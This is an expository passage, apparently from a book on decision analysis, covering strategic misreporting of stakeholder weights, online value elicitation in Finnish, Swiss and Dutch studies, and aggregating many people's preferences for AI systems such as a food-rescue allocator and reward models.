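The other response to the experiments is to doubt that a person has an overall value for the analyst to find. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who says that perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized". On this view, people have many goals with no common scale and solve problems as they arise. If so, asking more carefully would produce more orderly answers but would not bring the analyst closer to an overall value, because the person has none.

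Preference reversals are expected under both responses, so they don't favor either one. Better evidence would come from people who had gone through different careful procedures, seen their inconsistencies and had time to revise. If their weights converged and were still the same when elicited again later, this would support the idea that analysts can help people build a preference worth using. If each procedure led to different weights that were stable and satisfied the people who gave them, Krantz's doubt would be much harder to answer.

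The evidence is mixed. The two groups who judged 34 causes of death agreed closely on their relative seriousness, so people were not inventing all their answers on the spot. But their answers implied very different exchange rates with money, and public decisions often depend on those rates. Preference reversals disappeared in experimental markets, which shows that people can learn to be consistent, though the prices they give consistently can still be arbitrary.

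Rezaei has also tested weighting in a task with known correct answers. Both SMART and swing weighting produced weights that were too high for the less important attributes and too low for the more important ones. This shows that a method can distort judgements when correct answers exist, but it does not show whether a correct weight exists for an attribute such as fish.

Some researchers assume that preferences exist and try to infer them from behaviour. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 30 people's choices between mobile phone contracts, how long each choice took and where people looked. The model treats a long look at an attribute as a sign that it matters to the person. This may work for phone contracts, which most people have bought before, but in a decision about a river, people may look longer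 at an attribute because they don't understand it.

An analyst at the dam can still act on this uncertainty. If two careful methods give the fish 80 and 85 points, the difference hardly matters. If they give 80 and 130, the second set of weights makes Plan Y the best, and further calculation can't settle which set to use. The analyst should show the stakeholder both results and ask which trade-off she is prepared to defend. If she can't say, the analyst should report that the choice between Plans X and Y depends on the elicitation method.

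## Whether stakeholders misreport their weights

The way an analyst asks for weights can unintentionally distort them. Stakeholders may also distort their weights on purpose, because they know their answers affect what gets built.

### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose three groups each state a weight on savings at the dam. The finance group's true weight is 0.8, the town council's is 0.5 and the fishing group's is 0.2. The mean is 0.5, which selects Plan Z. The finance group strongly prefers Plan X, which wins if the mean is above 0.55, so it claims a weight of 1.0. This raises the mean to about 0.57, and X wins. If the fishing group responds by claiming 0, the mean returns to 0.5 and Z wins again.

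| Stated weights (finance, council, fishing) | Mean | Winner by the mean | Median | Winner by the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.50 | Z | 0.50 | Z |
| 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.567 | **X** | 0.50 | Z |
| 1.0, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | Z | 0.50 | Z |

The last row has the same winner as the first, but two of its three weights are now false. Anyone who reads those weights later will conclude that the finance group places no value on fish and that the fishing group would pay any amount for them.

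The finance group can claim 1.0 without knowing anything about the other groups. Raising the mean can only change the winner from Y to Z or from Z to X, and the finance group likes both changes, so the claim may help it and can't hurt it. The town council has a harder task because its favourite plan, Z, is in the middle. When the finance group claims 1.0 and the fishing group is honest, the council can make Z win again by claiming 0.4, but only if it knows which way the others have pulled the mean.

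If everyone exaggerates fully, the mean weight shows only the share of groups that favor each plan. Suppose three of five groups have a true weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.1. The mean of the true weights is 0.4, so Plan Y wins. If the first three claim 1 and the other two claim 0, the mean is 0.6 and Plan X wins. The mild preference of three groups then overrides the strong preference of two, although averaging was meant to reflect how strongly people feel.

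### What the median protects

The median, the middle answer in sorted order, stays at 0.5 in every row of the table. The finance group's weight is already above 0.5, so claiming a higher one doesn't change the median. The group could move the median only by claiming less than 0.5, which would favour the fish.

This protection works because there is only one free weight. As the weight on savings rises, the winning plan can only change to one that saves more and restores fewer fish, so a group never likes the result better when the final weight moves further from its own. Since a false answer can only leave the median where it is or move it further from the group's true weight, no group can gain by lying.

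However, the median ignores how strongly each group feels. With the five groups above, the median is 0.6 even when everyone is honest, so it selects X, as the mean does when everyone exaggerates.

The median also depends on who takes part. If the finance group brings in an ally whose weight is also 0.8, the median of the four answers is 0.65, and X wins without anyone lying.

Stakeholders can again gain by lying when there are several attributes. Suppose a new plan would bring back all the fish and improve the boating for $9 million a year. The analyst asks three groups what each improvement is worth to them and takes the median answer for each improvement.

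| Group | Fish, $ million a year | Boating, $ million a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Town council | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Boating club | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Median of each column | 6 | 2 | 7 |

The two medians add up to $8 million, so the analyst rejects the plan. The anglers wanted it, but exaggerating the value of fish won't help them, because they are already above that median. They can raise the median for boating, however, because their own answer is the median. If they claim that boating is worth $4 million, the medians add up to $10 million and the plan passes, although it isn't worth its cost to either of the other groups.

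Another problem with median weights is that they may not sum to 1. If three groups each put 0.8 on a different attribute and 0.1 on the other two, all three medians are 0.1. The analyst then has to rescale them, so a change in one weight affects all the others.

### What a manipulator needs to know

Voting theorists have studied misreporting for much longer than decision analysts have. Burgman, Regan and colleagues (2014) report in *Voting Systems for Environmental Decisions* that every voting rule is open to manipulation to some degree, and that manipulators generally need to know about other people's preferences. The median can't be manipulated in the dam example because the groups can't hold every possible ranking of the plans. For example, no weight on savings would make Z any group's last choice.

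In one example, seven stakeholders vote on whether to maximise the harvest, protect threatened species or improve public amenities. Three prefer the harvest, two prefer the species and two prefer the amenities, so the harvest wins. But the two who want amenities like the harvest least. If they vote for the species instead, the species win by four votes to three. To see this, they have to know that amenities can't win and that the two who prefer the species will vote for them.

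The person who writes the list of options can also manipulate a vote. Burgman and colleagues describe an option that wins by five votes to four. Someone who prefers the losing option adds another option similar to the winner, which splits the five votes, so the option that had lost now wins with four. This doesn't work on averaged weights if the scores stay fixed, because a copy of Plan Z would tie with Z. It can work if the analyst rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 whenever the list changes.

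When weights are averaged, how much a group needs to know to exaggerate safely depends on the number of attributes. The finance group needed to know nothing because there were only two. With a third attribute, exaggeration can backfire. Anglers who also care about boating might overstate their weight on fish to defeat the cheapest plan, and end up with a plan that restores the most fish but ruins the boating. They might like that plan less than the one honest weights would have produced. To avoid this, they would need to know the plans' scores and roughly what weights the others will report.

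In *Multiple Attribute Strategic Weight Manipulation With Minimum Cost*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2019) define strategic weight manipulation as deliberately setting weights to get a desired ranking of the options. They study groups whose members give ranges of weights, and assume that changing a member's original answer has a cost. At the dam, X wins if the three weights rise by a total of more than 0.15, no matter which group moves, so someone who wanted X would start with the group whose answer cost least to change.

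Asking each group at the start for a range for its weight can limit manipulation. If the finance group gives a range of 0.7 to 0.9 and the analyst holds it to that range, the group can raise the mean only to 0.533, and Z still wins. But a group that expects to be held to its range will give a wider one.

### A test with real money

These results show that people can gain by misreporting, but not how often they do it. Hämäläinen, in *Behavioural issues in environmental modelling*, calls Stefan Hajkowicz's *For the Greater Good?* (2012) the first test for strategic bias in an environmental negotiation. The negotiation used a multi-criteria method to divide funds among regions. Hajkowicz observed a moderate bias, with regions choosing weights that improved their own results.

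Dividing a fund gives people an especially strong reason to exaggerate. In an invented example, ten regions share $100 million according to how much of the eroded land and how many of the threatened species each one has. One region has 20 percent of the eroded land and 5 percent of the species. It thinks the two problems matter equally, but it claims that only erosion matters. This raises the average weight on erosion by 0.05 and the region's share by

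0.05 × (20 − 5) = 0.75 percentage points

or $750,000. Any exaggeration in the right direction brings in some money, whereas at the dam it pays only if it changes the winner. If the bias is only moderate when money is at stake, it may be smaller in a choice between a few plans, though people may also care more about a river than about a budget.

Weights that favour a region's own share also do not prove dishonesty, because people who live with erosion may sincerely believe it is the worst problem. A clearer test would be to collect weights before the regions knew how the weights would affect their shares, and again afterwards. If the weights moved towards each region's own interest, local experience would be a much less likely explanation.

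Using the median weight would only partly solve this problem. It stops a region from gaining by overstating the weight it wants, but it can't make the region answer on behalf of everyone. A region that cares only about its budget wants a budget weight of 1.0 and can truthfully report that.

### Misreporting to look good

Some people may misreport their weights to improve their image. Hämäläinen recalls that analysts used a multi-criteria model publicly when Finland's parliament debated a licence for a nuclear power plant. He points out that, in theory, a politician could state weights that show great concern for the environment and still support or oppose the plant.

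In the dam example, misreporting can be easy. A politician whose true weight is 0.8 values all the fish at $2.5 million a year, but she can claim a weight of 0.56, which values them at nearly $8 million. She then appears to care about fish roughly as much as the dam manager does, and X still ranks first in her model.

### Remedies

Analysts have several ways to discourage misreporting, but little evidence about how well they work. The Department of Energy and Sandia used some of them but made no comparison that could show whether people's answers became more honest. Hämäläinen says that how to avoid such behaviour in modelling is an open question.

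One remedy is to withhold the scores until people have given their weights, as the Department of Energy did with its managers. Someone who doesn't know how the options score can't easily tell which weights would help her favourite. This could work well for a list of several hundred computer-generated energy systems. It would do little at the dam, where everyone knows which plan is cheap and which is good for fish. Participants in a dispute may also insist on seeing the predicted effects before they give weights, and they often give better answers after seeing them.

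Asking people to defend their weights in front of the group is more promising if the analyst first turns the weights into trade-offs. To make X win, the finance group has to claim a weight above 0.95, which implies that all 10,000 fish are worth less than about $530,000 a year to it, when their true value to the group is $2.5 million. The others can then ask whether it would turn down a $1 million fish ladder that brought back every fish. A group that has to work with the others again may not want to say yes. But an audience also gives people more reason to look good, so they may pretend to be moderate instead of exaggerating. And if people hear each other's weights before the answers are final, they can use that information to manipulate the result. Analysts could collect the weights privately, hold the discussion, and ask anyone who changes an answer to explain why.

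Consistency checks detect confusion better than they detect lies. A lobbyist who has decided to report a value of $500,000 for the fish can pass by using that figure for every question, while an honest resident who is still forming her preferences may fail. False answers are harder to keep consistent across many attributes, but analysts shouldn't rely on that. A policy brief from Australia's Environmental Economics Research Hub, based on a study of choice experiments (in which people choose between described options), warned researchers not to assume that a complex task will prevent strategic answers, and advised them to give people an incentive to tell the truth.

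Another possibility is to penalise strategic answers. *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (2023) cites several proposals for doing this, or for otherwise defending against such answers, in group decisions. But an analyst can't tell from a stated weight alone whether it is strategic or sincere. A rule that gives less influence to anyone far from the average also gives less influence to a group that sincerely holds unusual values, and that group may have the most to lose.

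Making the result advisory lowers stakeholders' reward for lying about their weights, because a regulator can ignore a weight she doesn't believe. Some reward remains if she considers the result at all. Advisory status may also make stakeholders less willing to do the hard work of answering carefully.

With a separate model for each group, there is no average, so one group's exaggeration no longer changes a shared score. Exaggerating can even hurt the group that does it. The fish ladder that costs $1 million a year restores 4,000 fish, which score 0.5 on the dam manager's value curve. Adding it raises Plan X from 0.80 to 0.82 at the finance group's true weight on cost, but lowers it from 1.0 to 0.9 at a claimed weight of 1.0. An analyst searching for improvements would wrongly conclude that the group opposes the ladder, and might drop a plan that the group would have preferred. Once bargaining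 starts, however, the group again has a reason to exaggerate, because it can pretend to dislike the ladder and demand something in return for accepting it.

Burgman and colleagues suggest simulating a voting system in advance to see how people might manipulate it, and letting participants examine the rules before they choose one. Analysts could test weights in a similar way by working out how far each group would have to shift its stated weights to change the winning option. When three people's weights are averaged, one person who overstates a weight by 0.2 raises the mean by about 0.07, but with 30 people the mean rises by less than 0.01. If no single group can change the winner by claiming a weight of 0 or 1, the analyst only has to worry about groups that act together.

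Researchers could measure exaggeration without knowing anyone's true weights. They would tell a random half of the participants that the average of their weights will decide the matter, and the other half that the median will. The two halves should hold similar values, so if the first half reported weights much closer to 0 and 1, exaggeration would be the likely reason.

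## Eliciting values from thousands of people online

With 30,000 participants, one person who exaggerates the weight she gives an attribute hardly changes the average. Large numbers also make it harder to complain that the analyst picked the participants. But spending two hours with each person would take one analyst about 35 years of full-time work. Only a website can reach that many people, and the analyst won't be there to correct someone who misreads a question.

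### From interviews to a website in Finland

Finnish analysts first met this problem in lake regulation, deciding how high to keep a lake and when to let water out. In three projects between 1995 and 2003, they combined a steering group with personal interviews, in which an analyst and a stakeholder worked through a multi-criteria model together. They held more than 130 such interviews over five watercourse projects.

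In *Participatory multicriteria decision analysis with Web-HIPRE*, Mustajoki, Hämäläinen and Marttunen (2004) describe a program that put this kind of model on the web. They argue that stakeholders reach consensus more easily when they clearly understand each other's views, but people around a large lake often live far apart. With the program, a cottage owner could open the model at home, change a weight and see how the ranking changed.

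In 2006 the Finnish analysts still had very few web users, and they concluded that the public and the authorities would accept web participation only if individual projects made a strong commitment to it. Most people never tried to answer without help, so low use doesn't show that they would answer badly. To find out, we need studies that recruited people and had them answer the questions without help.

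### Swing weighting without a teacher

*Recommendations for online elicitation of swing weights from citizens in environmental decision-making* (Aubert, Esculier and Lienert, 2020) assessed whether swing weighting could work online for decisions about future wastewater systems. Users reported problems with this and other early versions, and the researchers later simplified the instructions. Clear instructions matter because someone who skips imagining every objective at its worst level is probably just saying how important each objective sounds. *Gamified online surveys* (Aubert, Scheidegger and Schmid, 2023) warns that the repetitive tasks may also overwhelm citizens who have no experienced analyst to guide them.

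Aubert, Schmid and Lienert (2023), in *Can online interfaces enhance learning for public decision-making?*, tested an improved website in German-speaking Switzerland. The topic was rural wastewater, with ten objectives and six options ranging from repairing the local treatment plant to treating waste in people's homes. A market research company invited people chosen to match the Swiss population in age and gender, and the survey excluded anyone who already knew a lot about wastewater.

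The site described every objective and option, and kept its instructions and a drawn example available throughout. A warning appeared if someone tried to give a lower-ranked improvement more points than a higher-ranked one. Some people used this plain version, while others played a game in which they ran for mayor of a town called New Waterton. They met animal characters who each championed one objective, and had to communicate their own preferences consistently to win votes.

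Each version also came with or without a "learning loop", which imitated what an analyst does in an interview. People weighted the objectives twice, first by swings and then by trade-offs, and the site showed them both results and let them revise. It also compared the ranking implied by their weights with the ranking they had given before weighting.

| Version | Started | Analysed | Equal or one-sided weights |
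|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 375 | 211 (56%) | 2 |
| Plain with learning loop | 459 | 201 (44%) | 17 |
| Game | 411 | 186 (45%) | 0 |
| Game with learning loop | 849 | 171 (20%) | 23 |

The researchers lost 63 percent of the people who started, mostly because participants gave up. This isn't surprising, since the median time was 42 minutes for the shortest version of the survey and 65 for the longest. A server failure added to the losses in the game, but some people wrote to say they had quit because it trivialised a serious subject.

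The last column counts people who gave all ten objectives nearly the same weight or put more than 95 percent on one of them. A few may have meant to, but 2 of the 397 people without the learning loop did this, compared with 40 of the 372 with it, and that difference is far too big to be luck. Perhaps people were tired, or noticed that equal weights are an easy way to remove an inconsistency. This kind of check helps in an interview, where the analyst can explain what went wrong, but it seems to have made some online answers worse.

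Aubert and colleagues still favour consistency checks but want simpler ones, such as asking whether people agree that one improvement matters more to them than another. *A survey-based priority elicitation protocol for community-based resource allocation decisions* likewise proposes asking large samples only which things they strictly prefer, using questions meant to keep them from ignoring the ranges. The resulting weights are less precise, but analysts already have methods for handling imprecision.

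The game did little for learning. Across all versions, people gained about 1.5 points out of 10 on a test about the objectives. Playing the game added roughly half a point and the learning loop added 0.4, but together they explained less than 2 percent of the variation. Fifteen percent of people scored lower at the end than at the start. *Gamified online survey to elicit citizens' preferences and enhance learning* (Aubert and Lienert, 2019) tested an earlier game with 107 students and found no significant difference. The newer result also covers only people who finished, and those who dislike games had more reason to drop out.

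More seriously, some players forgot they were supposed to give their own preferences and instead mediated between the citizens they met. An average of such answers would measure what people think others want. The game was also expensive to develop, whereas the code for the plain version is free to reuse.

### Inferring weights from a choice of policies

In participatory value evaluation, a method that Dutch researchers developed, analysts infer weights from people's choices instead of asking for the weights directly. Participants see a list of policies, what each would achieve and how much of a scarce resource it would use. They then recommend a package that stays within the limit on that resource.

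The model assumes that each person picks the package with the highest utility. Let B be the amount of the resource, cⱼ the amount that policy j uses, and yⱼ equal 1 if the person chooses policy j and 0 if not. If the policy has utility Ψⱼ and each unused unit of the resource has utility Ψ₀, the package is worth

U = Ψ₀(B − Σ cⱼyⱼ) + Σ Ψⱼyⱼ = BΨ₀ + Σ yⱼ(Ψⱼ − cⱼΨ₀)

The right-hand side shows that she should pick every policy that is worth more to her than the resource it uses, unless the total goes over the limit. The utility of a policy depends on its effects:

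Ψⱼ = exp(δⱼ + Σ βₖxⱼₖ + εⱼ)

Here xⱼₖ is the size of effect k, such as the number of extra deaths, and βₖ is its weight per unit. The constant δⱼ covers whatever people like or dislike about the policy apart from the listed effects, and εⱼ is random variation between people.

To estimate the weights, the analyst shows different people different numbers. For example, some people read that a policy will cause 200 deaths and others read that it will cause 1,000. If the second group chooses the policy less often, the size of the drop shows how much deaths matter to people. A computer then finds the values of β and δ under which people's actual choices are most likely.

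Unlike a swing weight, each β is a value per death or per household, so its meaning doesn't depend on the range of an attribute. But combining people's answers still requires comparing utility across people. The model gives an unused unit of the resource the same average utility for everyone, much as averaging dollar values at the dam assumes that a dollar matters equally to both groups.

### Advice on lifting the lockdown

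Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021), in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, used the method during the first wave of COVID-19, when the Dutch government was deciding which restrictions to relax between 20 May and 20 July 2020. They drew up eight options with officials and academics. The scarce resource was healthcare capacity, and participants could not recommend a package that raised the pressure on it by more than 50 percent. They were warned on the site that an increase above 25 percent would overstretch the system and that one above 40 percent would seriously overstretch it.

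In six days, 29,651 people took part. Most wanted some relaxation but not enough to overload hospitals badly. With average forecasts of the effects, the model's best package would reopen "contact professions", such as osteopathy and tattooing, reopen other businesses except hospitality, and let close relatives from different households meet. This would raise the pressure by 32 percent, well below the limit. With pessimistic forecasts, only the contact professions would reopen.

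The estimates also imply trade-offs between the effects:

| Effect | Amount as bad as 100 deaths among people over 70 |
|---|---|
| Deaths among people under 70 | 60 |
| People with permanent physical injuries | 470 |
| Households losing at least 15 percent of their income | 6,700 |

Mouter and colleagues reverse the comparison in the first row and report that 100 deaths among younger people count the same as 168 among older people. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the published standard errors give a 95 percent range of roughly 90 to 250 around the 168. So even with almost 30,000 participants, the data don't quite rule out that people count the two kinds of death equally.

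People also responded surprisingly little to the numbers. The constant for contact professions exceeds the one for hospitality by 0.49, which in this model affects choices as much as about 9,600 deaths among people over 70. The highest figure anyone saw for such deaths from reopening contact professions was 1,000. If half of the participants would choose a policy and the total is within the limit, adding 1,000 of these deaths reduces the share only slightly, to about 49 percent.

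One explanation is that people cared about things missing from the list of effects. Among 600 participants whose reasons the researchers counted, 159 wanted to save small firms in the contact professions from bankruptcy, and 113 said that lifting restrictions only in the northern provinces would undermine solidarity. But people may have skimmed the figures or distrusted them. Some became suspicious when they discovered that other participants had seen different numbers. We can't tell from choices on a website which explanation is right, but an interviewer could have asked participants whether they would still choose the policy if it caused 5,000 deaths.

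The comments also contained information nobody had asked for. Many people supported allowing family visits because they or others were already breaking the rule. But participants wrote more than 100,000 explanations, and the researchers had time to read those of only 2,237 people before the government's decision.

### Who takes part

The Dutch exercise is especially useful because it had two samples. A survey company invited members of its panel, chosen to represent Dutch adults in age and gender, and 3,358 completed the exercise for a small payment. Anyone else could join through an open website, and 26,293 people did so after wide media coverage.

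The open group was keener than the panel to end the lockdown. Its average package raised the pressure on healthcare by 32 percent, compared with 28 percent for the panel, and far fewer of its members opposed all relaxation. In the panel, 20 percent recommended reopening hospitality and 45 percent advised against it, while in the open group supporters outnumbered opponents. A government relying only on the open website would have misjudged public opinion on bars and restaurants. The main estimates pool the two samples, so 89 percent of the participants they are based on were self-selected.

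Analysts usually correct for unrepresentative samples by weighting respondents to match the population. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey about the dam and 600 of them have degrees, compared with 30 percent of local residents. Each graduate then counts as half a person and each other respondent as 1.75 people. If 70 percent of the graduates and 40 percent of the others want Plan Y, weighting lowers its support from 58 to 49 percent.

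Weighting works only for characteristics that the analyst has measured and that explain why the sample differs from the population. If anglers are twice as likely as their neighbours to answer, whether or not they have degrees, weighting by education leaves too many anglers in the sample. Mouter and colleagues corrected for the large number of highly educated participants and got the same best package. This suggests that education did not skew the result, but participants may still have been more or less eager to reopen than the population.

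A recent energy case shows that this danger is real. In *Participatory democracy in question*, Wolff, Mahieu and colleagues (2026) studied preferences for wind farm locations in a French public debate called "the sea in debate". Their two groups of respondents differed greatly in age, gender and education, and in where they wanted the wind farms. The researchers reweighted the data to balance the make-up of the groups, and concluded that the differences in make-up didn't explain the disagreement about locations. They advise policymakers to be cautious about inferring public opinion from such debates.

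An open website is also vulnerable to campaigns. An industry association can send the link to all its members, and their answers can skew the results even if they are honest. Running a separate panel, as the Dutch researchers did, at least lets the analyst see how far the open group differs from it. A panel has its own bias, since its members are people who agree to do surveys.

Large samples can reveal which groups disagree. In the Dutch data, women and people over 65 were more favourable to visits in nursing homes, and men with high incomes and education wanted to open up the most. People in the northern provinces were more favourable to lifting restrictions there, but even their best package left that option out. The Swiss water study had ten stakeholders, so an analyst could see that individuals differed but not whether each represented a wider group. But finding such patterns takes many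 people. Mouter and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 10,000 just to estimate the effects of the policies and their impacts reliably.

### Speed, accuracy and influence

Online methods are clearly faster. The Dutch researchers began designing their exercise on 9 April 2020 and delivered the final results on 6 May. By their account, Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion took more than a year to make its recommendations, and an American exercise on pandemic flu took eight months from planning to final report, although the discussions lasted only one month.

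How much this speed reduces accuracy is harder to estimate, because neither the Swiss nor the Dutch study compared its website with interviews. Mouter and colleagues expect people to form better preferences when they can question experts and talk to each other. More than 70 percent of their participants were convinced of their own advice, but people can be sure of an answer they haven't thought through. A direct test would be to interview a hundred randomly chosen online participants and count how many change their choices after someone explains the question.

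Both teams see online surveys as an addition to meetings. For example, a small citizens' panel could choose which policies the website presents and later turn the results into recommendations. This would reduce officials' control over the list of options.

About 80 percent of the Dutch participants thought the method was a good way to involve citizens in the decision. Only 40 percent said that taking part would help them accept the government's decision, and 18 percent said it would make them more likely to follow the rules. Most participants (69 percent) wanted politicians to give more weight to experts' advice than to citizens', while 5 percent wanted the reverse.

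The researchers sent draft results to the health ministry and the national public health institute on 4 May. On 6 May, the day they sent the final version, the government decided to start by reopening the contact professions, the participants' favourite option. It also kept the same rules for every region, as participants had wanted. But officials had been considering the options since early April, and the government could easily have made the same choices without the exercise. Mouter and colleagues say they don't know whether their results had any influence, or even whether parliament received the report.

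## Eliciting many people's values for one AI system

The Dutch government did not have to follow the advice it received from almost 30,000 people. But if developers build people's answers into an algorithm, those answers affect every decision it makes. An early attempt to do this with real stakeholders, at a food charity in Pittsburgh, used methods close to those of decision analysis.

### Sharing out surplus food

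412 Food Rescue matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations that can use it, such as shelters and food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. When researchers set out to build an algorithm for the charity, its dispatchers were matching every donation by hand, sometimes more than 100 in a day. Twenty percent of the recipient organisations were getting 70 percent of the donations.

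The charity wanted to distribute food more fairly, which meant deciding how much further volunteers should drive to reach people in greater need. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work on this question with three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six people from donor organisations. The people who ate the food did not take part, so staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for them. The researchers explain that these people rarely knew how the food had reached them and that the charity had no contact details for them.

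The algorithm used eight factors that had come up often in earlier interviews with stakeholders, including travel time, the recipient's size, local poverty and the number of weeks since its last donation. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented recipients should get a donation. A computer then fitted a weight βᵢⱼ for person i on each factor j, so that recipient x had the utility

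uᵢ(x) = Σ βᵢⱼxⱼ

plus a random error, which allows for people sometimes choosing the option they usually like less. This is an additive model with straight-line value functions, inferred from choices.

Participants could also write their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor. The 15 people who finished the study compared the two models without being told which was which. Ten chose the fitted model as representing them better, and five chose their own rule. *WeBuildAI* reports that, on average, the fitted models predicted about 83 percent of people's answers to 50 new questions, and the written rules about 78 percent. For one volunteer, the fitted model predicted only 56 percent, little better than chance.

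Writing a rule and fitting a model to a person's choices sometimes produced different values. One staff member's written rule favoured poor areas, but her choices between recipients favoured short journeys because the questions reminded her of her daily work. She kept the model fitted to her choices. A man from a recipient organisation kept his own rule, which predicted 76 percent of his answers, over a fitted model that predicted 90 percent, because he thought policy should follow from principles. Predictive accuracy can't show that he was wrong, since it measures agreement with the case-by-case choices he distrusted.

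### Letting the models vote

For each donation, all 23 models rank the available recipients, and the Borda rule converts the rankings into points. If there are m recipients, a model's first choice gets m − 1 points, its second gets m − 2 and its last gets none.

Nearly all the participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they suggested giving 46 percent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. The researchers adopted these figures and divided each group's votes equally among its members, so one staff member had as much influence as eight donors. The vote shares serve as scaling constants, which the people involved rarely set openly.

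The Borda rule ignores how strongly a model favours one recipient over another, and its result can depend on which other recipients are on the list. In the researchers' example, one voter ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. Option *b* wins with 3 points, against 2 for *a* and 1 for *c*. If *c* drops out, perhaps because that pantry is closed that day, *a* and *b* tie with one point each. Keeney's condition about dropping an option rules out this kind of change.

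Lee and her co-authors tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations:

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = all get the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

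The algorithm did better on all four measures, but this doesn't show how much the stakeholders' values contributed. Dispatchers handling 100 donations a day tended to choose recipients they had used recently, and a program that considers every recipient might beat them with almost any sensible weights. Choosing recipients at random did even better than the algorithm on inequality, scoring 32. Rerunning the algorithm with equal weights on all factors would have been a more useful comparison, since equal weights favoured much the same options as elicited ones in the Swiss water study.

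The researchers planned a field trial in which a dispatcher would choose from the algorithm's top 12 recipients. Their framework has also influenced later theory. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) proposes a ranking rule that aims to be proportional over a series of decisions. Without proportionality, a group with a fifth of the votes could lose on every donation.

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices* (2020) criticises the whole approach, using the assignment of students to schools as its example. It argues that such systems assume that people have fixed preferences over the available options, that these preferences cover everything that matters to them, and that some combination of them is best for the group. Researchers have since tested whether people's preferences are fixed.

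### Choosing who gets a kidney, ten times

Unlike most experiments on weights, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people the same questions repeatedly. In two studies, with 30 and 82 people recruited online, participants chose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, time on the waiting list, number of elderly dependents, hours they could work afterwards and body weight. Participants completed up to ten sessions of 60 pairs over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, in a different order each time so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

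In the larger study, when nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals gave the same answer at least 99 percent of the time. When people disagreed about a pair, they departed from their own usual answer 10 to 18 percent of the time on average across the two studies. This measure overstates how consistent people are, because someone who tossed a coin for each of a pair's 20 appearances in the larger study would still give the more frequent answer about 59 percent of the time.

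In a large group, this wavering mostly cancels out. In one case, 63 percent of answers favoured Patient A. If people on both sides went against their usual answer 14 percent of the time, then about 68 percent of people usually favoured A, so asking everyone once would understate the majority without reversing it. At the food charity, where each staff member had 15 percent of the votes, one person's mood on the day of the interview could matter more.

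People changed their answers more often on cases they found difficult or took longer to answer. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and found significant differences in the models' predictions, so some people may have changed how they decided. Part of that difference could be noise, because each session provided only about 60 answers. The participants also weren't deciding for real patients, and two weeks is short compared with the life of a policy. Still, a developer can use the result by repeating some questions and sending cases where people change their answers to a human, instead of treating one answer as a settled preference.

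### What OpenAI asked the public

A general-purpose chatbot has users all over the world, so its stakeholders are harder to list than a food charity's. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the company's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all of them could read English.

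Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is debatable, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants also scored lists of criteria for a good answer and wrote their own criteria, but they didn't review the Spec itself. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers. Three of the four answers to each prompt were meant to represent different realistic opinions about how to respond.

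OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers by applying the Spec. On average, people agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons that aren't in the Spec.

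OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. In the other, a model proposed changes and checked whether they would raise agreement. The researcher noticed things the model missed. For example, people would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read a million people's responses.

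Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned products and practical limits, and adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that OpenAI changed its guidance on political content, and that the requests it didn't adopt included those for tailored political content and erotica for adults.

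In this exercise, OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. It also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. The result is therefore useful for finding rules that most people dislike, but it provides little guidance on what to do when people are evenly split.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026) released data that pair contested prompts with explicit criteria, so readers can see why a crowd preferred an answer. They report that scores based on these criteria predict rankings they hadn't used to build the scores. Such data are closer to multicriteria mapping than rankings alone are.

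Changing the written rules for a model doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind the Spec or accidentally teach a model something that conflicts with it. Finding out what public input changed therefore requires testing the models as well as reading the rules.

### One reward model for many people

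Developers also use people's rankings to train models directly. They usually fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, to a large set of comparisons, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. In the standard form,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Each answer gets one score, regardless of who the raters were. If the raters disagree, the fitting process determines how much each one counts, even though nobody has chosen scaling constants.

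Suppose that 60 percent of raters usually prefer answer A, 40 percent usually prefer answer B, and everyone makes the same number of comparisons. The score depends on how consistently each side answers:

| How often A's supporters pick A | How often B's supporters pick B | Share of all choices for A | r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 52% | +0.10 |
| 62% | 98% | 38% | −0.49 |
| 100% | 98% | 61% | +0.44 |

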